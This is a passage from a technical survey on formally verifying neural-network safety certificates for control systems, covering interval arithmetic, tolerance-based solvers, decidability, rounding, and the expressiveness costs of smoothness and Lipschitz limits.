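For systems with noise, the verifier also has to enclose the trace term in the generator. Neustroev and colleagues do this with interval arithmetic for a supermartingale certificate $V$. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected future value never exceeds its present value, and $V$ behaves like one until the system settles in the target or gets too close to the unsafe states. They compute the second derivatives of $V$ with the layer-by-layer Hessian formula from the section on curvature, replacing each number in it with an interval.

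For $\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1)$ on the interval from 0 to 0.5, this approach bounds the second derivative between $-1.41$ and $-0.97$, while the true range is $-1.28$ to $-1.05$. The computed bounds are both negative, which proves that the function is concave throughout the interval without using a third derivative.

Their verifier starts with a grid of 400 cells per axis for a noisy inverted pendulum and 200 for a two-dimensional version of geometric Brownian motion, a process whose noise grows with the state. It then works in three steps:

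1. It finds the largest upper bound on $V$ in the cells that contain starting states and the smallest lower bound in those that contain unsafe states. If these are $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$, the probability of reaching the target safely is at least $1 - \hat\alpha/\hat\beta$, provided that $V$ decreases on average as required.
2. It computes an upper bound on $\mathcal{L}V$ in each cell where $V$ must decrease on average.
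3. It splits any cell where that bound isn't negative into four and repeats the calculation, up to five times for the pendulum and twice for the other system.

Training uses a stricter condition than the proof requires, to leave room for loose bounds. Proving a probability of 90% requires $V$ to increase by a factor of 10 from the starting states to the unsafe ones, but training targets a factor of 40. The training loss also penalizes the product of the norms of the weight matrices, because smaller weights make the intervals narrower, so a Lipschitz bound is useful in training even though the proof doesn't depend on it.

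The certificates have two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. A verification attempt took 15 seconds on average for the pendulum and 21 seconds for the other system. Training needed an average of 3.2 attempts for the pendulum and 11.2 for the other system before the proof succeeded.

As printed, step 2 leaves out the cells in which $V$ may lie on either side of one of its limits. Such a cell can contain states where $V$ must decrease, so a complete proof must also cover it.

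### Solvers with a numerical tolerance

The solver dReal, released in 2013, also splits boxes and discards parts of them with interval arithmetic. We give it the negation of the property, so to prove $g \le 0$ we ask whether any state in the region has $g(x) > 0$. We also choose a small positive number $\delta$. It returns one of two answers:

- "Unsatisfiable" means that no such state exists. The property is proved exactly, and the tolerance doesn't weaken it.
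- "δ-satisfiable" means that a solution exists if we relax every constraint by $\delta$. Here, some state satisfies $g(x) > -\delta$, apart from a similar tolerance on the edges of the region.

The second answer doesn't refute the property. If the largest value of $g$ is $-0.0005$ and $\delta$ is 0.001, dReal may answer "δ-satisfiable" even though the property is true. Repeating the search with $\delta = 0.0001$ then proves the property. We can check whether a returned state is a real counterexample by evaluating $g$ there.

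No choice of $\delta$ helps if the largest value of $g$ is exactly zero, so a Lyapunov check with dReal also has to leave out a small ball around the target.

### Does an exact method exist?

Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every property of a tanh or sigmoid network exactly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski raised and that has been open since the 1950s. Tarski had shown that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, and he asked whether the same is true if we add the exponential function.

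If such an algorithm exists, it can also verify sigmoid and tanh networks. The equation $y = S(x)$, where $S$ is the sigmoid, is equivalent to

$$(e^x + 1)\,y = e^x,$$

so we can rewrite any question about a sigmoid network as a statement with exponentials. Tanh works in the same way.

The reverse direction is harder, because we have to express multiplication and exponentials using only weighted sums and activation functions. Isac and colleagues first construct the logarithm. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

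$$S^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \ln(1 + x) = \ln x.$$

A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, since $\ln(ab) = \ln a + \ln b$. This is enough to express a restricted exponential function, and by an earlier theorem, deciding statements about this function would answer Tarski's question.

The term $\ln(1+x)$ comes from a less common activation, NLReLU, defined as $\ln(1 + \max(0,x))$. The equivalence therefore holds for networks that may also use NLReLU. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, the paper proves just the first direction, so an algorithm for them might exist even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. *Verisig* (2018) shows that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on their weights.

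Verifying ReLU networks, by contrast, is NP-complete, so it can take a very long time, but an algorithm can always finish with the right answer by checking the activation patterns one by one.

The open question matters only when the largest value of $g$ is exactly zero, so the property holds with no margin. If the largest value is below zero, a branch-and-bound method whose bounds tighten as the boxes shrink will eventually prove the property, and if it is above zero, the method will eventually find a counterexample. At exactly zero, the method may keep splitting boxes forever. Allowing a small error removes this case, and Isac and colleagues cite a proof that computing a network's output range to within a given tolerance is NP-complete for both smooth and ReLU activations.

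### Enclosures and Lipschitz checks on the same function

The table gives the range that each method proves for the two-neuron function $f$ on the interval from 0 to 0.5. The Lipschitz and curvature bounds start from the midpoint and use the global constants 1 and 1.54 from earlier sections.

| Method | Proven range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 1.233 to 1.733 | 0.500 |
| Interval arithmetic | 1.224 to 1.667 | 0.443 |
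| Slope and curvature bound | 1.356 to 1.611 | 0.254 |
| Lines with tangents at the midpoints | 1.367 to 1.562 | 0.195 |
| Lines with the best tangents | 1.367 to 1.523 | 0.156 |
| True range | 1.367 to 1.523 | 0.156 |

The ranking can change for other functions, but the rates at which the errors shrink hold more generally. On small boxes, the error of a Lipschitz bound or of interval arithmetic is roughly proportional to the width of the box. The error of the lines is proportional to the square of the width, because a smooth curve looks almost straight at small scales. The curvature bound had the same advantage on the six-dimensional grid, but the lines don't require a separate curvature constant. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

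Each enclosure takes more computation than a point check, which needs only one evaluation of $g$. The lines also have to be recalculated for every box, while a global Lipschitz constant is computed once and works for any grid. But an enclosure adapts to each box and benefits from saturated neurons, as a local Lipschitz constant does.

The better approach can depend on how the network was trained. On the four-layer sigmoid classifiers described earlier, CROWN did better after ordinary training, and the curvature bound did better after training with a curvature penalty.

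Enclosures also require a formula for everything in the condition. If part of the system is a simulator that we can only run, we cannot propagate intervals through it and may have to rely on a Lipschitz constant instead.

### Rounding

A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a calculated bound can be slightly wrong. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore gives 100 million after rounding, and subtracting 100 million then gives 0 instead of 1. A verifier that used this 0 as an upper bound would accept the false claim that the true result is at most 0.

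Outward rounding prevents this by rounding lower ends down and upper ends up. In the example, it stores the sum as the interval from 100,000,000 to 100,000,008. Subtracting 100 million leaves an interval from 0 to 8, which is loose but contains the correct answer. The verifier must round outward in every operation, including when it evaluates tanh and computes the coefficients of its lines. Lipschitz proofs must also account for rounding error, both in the constant and in the values of $g$ at the checked points.

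Outward rounding makes the proof valid for the exact function that the stored weights define. The deployed network also rounds, so its results depend on the precision and the order in which it adds numbers. Interval arithmetic covers those results if it follows the same operations in the same order and precision. Linear relaxation rearranges the calculation, so it needs an extra allowance for the network's rounding. Exact verification of the deployed arithmetic can be harder. Isac and colleagues cite a result that verifying quantised ReLU networks, which store numbers with only a few bits, is PSPACE-hard for properties stated in terms of those bits. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

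Rounding in a certificate network often doesn't matter, because if the controller is fixed, the certificate is used only in the proof and never has to run on the real system. Rounding in the controller does affect safety, but we can treat it as a small error in the input and include it in the condition we verify.

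## What do smoothness and Lipschitz limits cost in expressiveness?

Verification is easier when a network has no kinks and no steep slopes, but ruling these out limits which functions the network can represent. A smooth network can still approximate a ReLU network as closely as we like, though its curvature grows as the approximation improves. A Lipschitz limit excludes some functions however many neurons we add.

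### Rounding off a kink

To measure the cost of smoothness, we can replace ReLU with a softplus of adjustable sharpness $\beta$,

$$s_\beta(x) = \frac{\ln(1 + e^{\beta x})}{\beta}.$$

This curve lies above ReLU everywhere, with the largest gap, $\ln 2/\beta$, at zero. Its slope stays between 0 and 1 for every $\beta$, so its Lipschitz constant doesn't change, but its higher derivatives grow with $\beta$. Rescaling the softplus values in the activation table gives maximum absolute values of $\beta/4$ for the second derivative and about $0.096\beta^2$ for the third.

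| Sharpness $\beta$ | Largest error | Largest second derivative | Largest third derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 0.035 | 5 | 38 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | 962 |

Halving the error doubles the curvature and quadruples the Hessian's Lipschitz constant. In a six-dimensional grid proof where these terms dominate, halving the error therefore requires 64 times as many points if the condition contains the gradient, and 4,096 times as many if it contains the Hessian. A condition on the output alone needs no extra points.

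A cleverer activation can't do much better. Suppose a function $s$ stays within $\delta$ of ReLU and its curvature never exceeds $K$. Then for any $h > 0$,

$$s(h) + s(-h) - 2s(0) \le Kh^2.$$

For ReLU itself, the left-hand side equals $h$. Moving each value by at most $\delta$ can lower it by at most $4\delta$, so $K \ge (h - 4\delta)/h^2$. The strongest bound comes from $h = 8\delta$, which gives

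$$K \ge \frac{1}{16\delta}.$$

Softplus with error $\delta$ has curvature $\ln 2/(4\delta)$, about 2.8 times this minimum. Lowering the whole curve by half its largest error reduces the factor to 1.4. Joining the two straight parts of ReLU with a parabola and lowering the curve in the same way reaches the minimum exactly, but the second derivative jumps, so this curve is unsuitable when the condition contains a Hessian. The same reasoning with four equally spaced points shows that the third derivative must reach at least $1/(432\delta^2)$, so its quadratic growth in $1/\delta$ is also unavoidable.

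In a network, the errors of the neurons add up. The diamond-shaped function $1 - |x_1| - |x_2|$ has four ReLU neurons, so keeping a softplus version within 0.01 of it everywhere requires $\beta \approx 277$. The curvature is then about 139 and the Hessian Lipschitz constant about 14,800. The smooth version lies below the original here, so its safe set is slightly smaller and the error is in the safe direction.

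### Does a smooth certificate always exist?

A more basic worry is that some safe systems might have only certificates with kinks. Without noise, we can rule this out whenever the certificate has a margin. Suppose $B$ has Lipschitz constant $L_B$ and satisfies $\nabla B \cdot f \le -m$ wherever its gradient exists. Replace $B(x)$ with a smooth weighted average of $B$ over a ball of radius $r$ around $x$. The new gradient at $x$ is the same weighted average of the nearby gradients. The velocity at each nearby point differs from $f(x)$ by at most $L_f r$, so the averaged function $\bar B$ satisfies

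$$\nabla \bar B \cdot f \le -m + L_B L_f r.$$

This is still negative if $r < m/(L_B L_f)$. Averaging also changes the values of $B$ by at most $L_B r$, so the other conditions still hold if they originally held with a margin.

The argument fails with noise. Averaging a kink that bends the wrong way produces a large second derivative there, and the generator can become positive. But if the system is safe enough, a different smooth certificate may exist. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification*, proves that one does under certain assumptions. The certificate $v(x,t)$ is an upper bound on the probability that a system starting at $x$ leaves the safe set within time $t$. It must satisfy four conditions:

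- $\partial v/\partial t \ge \mathcal{L}v$ throughout the safe set, where $\mathcal{L}$ acts on $x$.
- $v \ge 1$ on the edge of the safe set.
- $v \ge 0$ at $t = 0$.
- $v(x,T) \le \epsilon$ at every starting state.

If we follow $v$ along a path while its second argument counts down from $T$ to zero, its expected value never rises. The value of $v$ is at least 1 when a path reaches the edge, so the probability of leaving by time $T$ is at most $\epsilon$.

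Xue also proves the converse. If the probability of leaving is strictly below $\epsilon$ from every starting state, a smooth $v$ exists and can be a polynomial. The proof starts from the true exit probability, which satisfies the first two conditions with equality but jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge when $t = 0$. Starting at a slightly later time removes the jump, and adding a small growing term leaves some slack in all four conditions. A polynomial whose value and derivatives are close enough to those of the resulting function then also satisfies the conditions.

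A large enough tanh network would fit too. *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber, 2026) cites earlier results on using a network to approximate a smooth function and its derivatives at the same time.

For example, consider the earlier problem of a Brownian motion that starts at 0 and must stay between $-1$ and 1 for one unit of time. The true probability of failure is about 63%, while the certificates $|x|$ and $x^2$ gave bounds of 80% and 100%. The smooth function

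$$v(x,t) = 1 - \cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi x}{2}\Big)\,e^{-\pi^2 t/8}$$

satisfies Xue's first three conditions and proves a bound of 71%. Adding a second cosine with suitable coefficients brings it down to 66%.

The assumptions exclude many systems that engineers care about. Noise must push the system in every direction at every safe state. That rules out deterministic systems and a pendulum whose random forces change its speed but don't directly change its angle. The safe set must be bounded and have a smooth edge, so it can't be a box. For deterministic systems, Xue cites separate work with conditions that are necessary and sufficient.

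The theorem also doesn't limit how steep the certificate is. If the late start in the proof is 0.01, the slope for Brownian motion reaches about 8 near the edge and the curvature about 48. These grow like $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ and $1/\delta$ as the delay $\delta$ shrinks, although gentler certificates may work if the threshold isn't tight. (The curvature of the single cosine never exceeds 2.5.)

Xue notes that even for polynomials, we can't know the required degree in advance. Searching through increasing degrees eventually succeeds when the system and its sets have polynomial descriptions. In the experiments, Xue restricts the coefficients to between $-100$ and 100 for numerical stability, which removes this guarantee.

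Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, proves a similar result for systems that must eventually reach a target without first leaving the safe set. In the simplest form, the certificate is at least $\epsilon$ at the starting states, at most 1 on the edge of the target and at most 0 on the edge of the safe set. Between these edges, it satisfies $\mathcal{L}v \ge \alpha v$ for some $\alpha > 0$. The constant $\alpha$ discounts late arrivals, which makes the bound slightly too low but leaves the slack the polynomial needs. For a Brownian motion that starts halfway between the target and the unsafe states, the true probability is 50%. The method can prove any lower bound below 48.8% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and any below 49.9% with $\alpha = 0.01$.

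### The gap between safe and unsafe states

A Lipschitz limit has a cost that we can calculate from the geometry of the problem. Suppose a barrier function is at least $\eta$ on the safe states and at most $-\eta$ on the unsafe ones, and the two sets are a distance $d$ apart. It has to fall by $2\eta$ over that distance, so

$$L \ge \frac{2\eta}{d}.$$

A proof from samples with covering radius $r$ also needs a margin $\eta \ge Lr$. Together these give $L \ge 2Lr/d$, and therefore

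$$d \ge 2r.$$

$L$ no longer appears, so a steeper barrier doesn't help, and neither does a larger network or a different activation. In the box $[-1,1]^6$, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate, a gap of 0.1 requires 20 points per axis, or 64 million in total. A gap of 0.01 requires 200 per axis, or $6.4 \times 10^{13}$ in total.

The covering argument needs the margin only at the checked points, so only the nearest safe and unsafe *checked* points must be at least $2r$ apart. The safe and unsafe sets themselves can sometimes touch. For example, if the safe states are the positive numbers and the unsafe states are the negative numbers, $h(x) = Lx$ passes when the checked points nearest zero are $r$ and $-r$. This works because the cells line up exactly with the boundary, which is hard to arrange around a curved obstacle.

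The bound $L \ge 2\eta/d$ can't be improved without more information, because half the difference between the distance to the unsafe set and the distance to the safe set has Lipschitz constant 1 and separates the sets with $\eta = d/2$. A network that can represent every function with Lipschitz constant 1 can therefore separate the sets with the largest $\eta$ the bound allows, but common ways of enforcing the Lipschitz limit exclude many of those functions.

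### Layers that can't stretch distances

The simplest way to keep a network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 is to keep the norm of every weight matrix at or below 1 and use an activation such as ReLU or tanh, because the product of the norms then bounds the network's constant. But every such network with one hidden layer differs from $|x|$ by at least 0.25 somewhere on the interval from $-1$ to 1.

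To see why, write the network as $\sum_j v_j\,\sigma(w_j x + b_j)$ plus a constant. Its slope is $\sum_j v_j w_j\,\sigma'(w_j x + b_j)$, where every $\sigma'$ lies between 0 and 1. The norms limit the sum of $|v_j w_j|$ to 1, so the slopes at any two points differ by at most 1, while the slope of $|x|$ jumps by 2. Comparing values at $-1$, 0 and 1, as we did for softplus, then shows that the error is at least 0.25. Two ReLU neurons achieve this error with $\tfrac12|x| + \tfrac14$, so adding neurons to that layer can't reduce it further.

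Deeper networks have a similar problem. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that if such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear. When we compute the gradient backwards through the layers, no layer can lengthen it, so every layer must preserve its length exactly. A ReLU layer does this only if every neuron that affects the output is on, and then the layer is linear. In the paper's experiments, training under the limit pushed the ReLU neurons towards being on most of the time.

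Anil and colleagues solve this with an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's inputs into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, we can write $|x|$ exactly:

1. The first layer computes $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$.
2. Sorting puts the larger first, which gives $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$.
3. The last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$, which gives $|x|$.

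Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 when the limit applies to the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a weight matrix. They leave open whether this also holds when the limit applies to the Euclidean norm.

The weight matrices also have to preserve lengths, so capping their norms isn't enough. Anil and colleagues use an iteration that moves every singular value towards 1. In its simplest version, each step replaces a singular value $s$ with $s(3 - s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Values that start below 1 never exceed it, so stopping early still keeps the norm at most 1, apart from rounding error. Luo and colleagues describe an alternative, the Cayley transform, which computes a length-preserving matrix directly from a formula but can't produce every such matrix.

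GroupSort has a kink wherever two numbers in a group are equal, so it doesn't suit a condition that contains the Hessian, though it does suit Lipschitz certificates for classifiers. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, because a function of one variable whose slope is always 1 or $-1$ can't change direction without a kink. A smooth one must therefore be a straight line.

A different architecture can also remove the limitation. A residual layer adds its original input to the result of the activation, so with an ordinary ReLU it can compute $x - 2\max(0,x) = -|x|$. This function has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at zero. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that a class of residual ReLU networks can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region, and that a hidden dimension three larger than the input dimension is enough.

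The same layer works with softplus. The slope of $x - 2s_\beta(x)$ is $-\tanh(\beta x/2)$, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1. The maximum error from $-|x|$ is $2\ln2/\beta$, and the maximum curvature is $\beta/2$. A smooth network can therefore get close to the kinked function without breaking the Lipschitz limit, but, as before, its curvature grows as the error shrinks.

A smaller Lipschitz constant may also help when the data is noisy. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) compared GroupSort networks with unconstrained ReLU networks of the same size. Without noise, the ReLU networks had slightly smaller worst-case errors, but their Lipschitz constants exceeded the target function's constant of 1. With noise, the GroupSort networks did better, while the ReLU networks overfitted and reached a constant of about 2.7.

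### A classifier can shrink its scores

In a 2022 paper on misconceptions about Lipschitz-limited networks, Béthune and colleagues argued that a Lipschitz limit need not reduce a classifier's accuracy. A two-class classifier's prediction depends only on the sign of its score $F(x)$. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant 1,000, then $F/1000$ has constant 1 and the same decision boundary. The certified radius doesn't change either, because it is the score divided by the Lipschitz constant.

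*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the best possible score of this kind. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant 1, $|F(x)|$ cannot exceed the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. The signed distance (positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other) reaches this limit everywhere, so its certified radius is exact. The signed distance usually has kinks at points equally close to two parts of the boundary.

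A suitable function exists, but training may not find it. Suppose two classes are 0.1 apart. With Lipschitz constant 1, the scores at the closest points can be no better than 0.05 and $-0.05$. The logistic loss there is then 0.668, barely below the 0.693 for scores of zero, so classifying those points correctly does little to lower the loss. Training can lower it more by increasing the scores of easy points. Multiplying the scores by 100 inside the loss reduces the loss at the close points to 0.007 without moving the decision boundary. This multiplier controls how much training favours accuracy over large certified radii.

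*LiST* (2026) notes that certified methods have traditionally fixed the Lipschitz constant at 1. By the rescaling argument, choosing 1 does not itself reduce expressiveness, and this also holds for a barrier condition that is linear in the barrier function.

Rescaling is less useful if we also limit the norm of every layer in a smooth network. By the composition rule for curvature bounds, each hidden tanh layer then adds at most 0.770 to the curvature. Suppose a score must equal $m$ at two points and $-m$ at their midpoint, which is 0.1 from each. A Lipschitz constant of 1 allows $m$ up to 0.05. The second difference is $4m$, so with one hidden layer the curvature limit allows $m$ up to only $0.770 \times 0.1^2/4 \approx 0.0019$. This makes the certified radius at least 26 times smaller than the Lipschitz limit alone would allow. The curvature limit permits the full radius only with 26 or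 more hidden layers.

### Fitting noisy labels with a gentle slope

More parameters can lower the steepness that a network needs to fit its training data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove this for data with noisy labels. They consider $n$ random examples with $d$ inputs each, and models with $p$ parameters. Under certain conditions, any model that fits the labels better than the noise level must, with high probability, have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

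$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit the data, but the model then has a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt d$. Bringing it down to a constant takes about $nd$ parameters. The authors call this smooth interpolation, but "smooth" here means a small Lipschitz constant, not the existence of derivatives.

The proof covers high-dimensional distributions on which the values of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ typically vary by only about $L/\sqrt d$. The probability that one such fixed function matches $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-c\,nd/L^2}$ for some constant $c$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent only about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$ for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels.

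For the MNIST digits, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, $nd$ is about 47 million. This figure is only a rough guide, because real images don't follow the distributions in the theorem. The result also has little bearing on barrier functions, because their inequalities contain no random labels to fit. For image classifiers, it suggests that small networks are at a disadvantage under a tight Lipschitz limit.

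### Accuracy under a Lipschitz limit

Recent work is consistent with that. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they report that certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks. They also introduced a new architecture and a way to train the weights directly as length-preserving matrices, so size wasn't the only change. Because the earlier networks were constrained too, the comparison doesn't measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

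*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies the approach to the harder task of labelling every pixel of an image. It constrains an established network, DeepLabV3, and reports that enforcing the limit adds little training time.

Abdeen and colleagues report competitive accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a method that enforces the LipSDP bound during training. To make it practical for large networks, they replace the single large condition with one condition per layer. They prove that the best value for each layer is the squared norm of its weights, so the faster version reduces to the norm product and loses LipSDP's main advantage. It also checks each condition only on randomly chosen subspaces, so a proof should use directly computed norms of the final weights.

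Limiting curvature as well can cost further accuracy, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network described earlier whose layers all had Lipschitz constant 1.

### Tanh networks that samples can't identify

A smooth network's output can still change a lot between sample points. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision*, study an algorithm that can query an unknown tanh network but has no access to its weights. The algorithm can choose each query based on previous answers and use any amount of computation. The only other restriction is that the computer rounds very small numbers to zero.

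One of their examples has 15 inputs, 12 layers, 45 neurons per layer and no weight larger than 2. It assumes a computer that treats numbers below $10^{-69}$ as zero, a coarser threshold than that of ordinary double precision, which can store numbers down to about $10^{-308}$. Even with $10^{71}$ samples, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.49 everywhere. Two such networks can agree to within $2 \times 10^{-69}$ at every sampled point and still differ by about 0.5 somewhere else.

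The proof builds networks whose outputs are large inside a tiny cube and negligible outside it. It uses repeated $\tanh(ax)$ layers with $a > 1$, which push values near zero apart and pull other values towards one of two fixed points. For $a = 2$, the fixed points are about $\pm0.96$, and each layer doubles small differences near zero and shrinks small differences near a fixed point to about a sixth.

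An earlier result for ReLU networks needed no rounding, because a ReLU network can be exactly zero outside a cube. A tanh network can't be zero on a whole region unless it is zero everywhere, so infinitely precise samples would in principle reveal the bump. Grohs and Trödler show that rounding removes this advantage of tanh on a real computer.

The weights in the example look small, but the networks can be extremely steep. A 45-by-45 matrix filled with 2s has norm 90, and there are ten matrices of that size. A Lipschitz limit excludes the steep functions that make samples uninformative. If the Lipschitz constant is 1 and we measure distance by the largest change in any input, one sample at the centre of the unit cube determines the network to within 0.5 everywhere in the cube. A grid with two points per axis, 32,768 in total, determines it to within 0.25.

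The theorem matters when a controller or simulator is available only as a black box. It doesn't apply to a verifier with access to the weights, because such a verifier can compute a Lipschitz bound or enclose the output directly.

These bumps are worst cases, and typical untrained networks vary much more gently. Dick and colleagues study wide tanh networks with random weights under Xavier initialization, a standard scaling. Each hidden weight matrix has norm close to 2, so the norm product roughly doubles with each layer. But they prove that, with high probability, the first derivatives have a bound that doesn't depend on depth. For mixed derivatives of order $k$, the bound grows only like the depth to the power $k - 1$, so the second-order bound is proportional to depth.

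The required width grows roughly with the cube of the depth and the square of the number of inputs. The main result covers only mixed derivatives in which each input appears at most once, so it leaves out the diagonal of the Hessian. It describes networks before training, so a verifier still has to bound the derivatives of the trained network.
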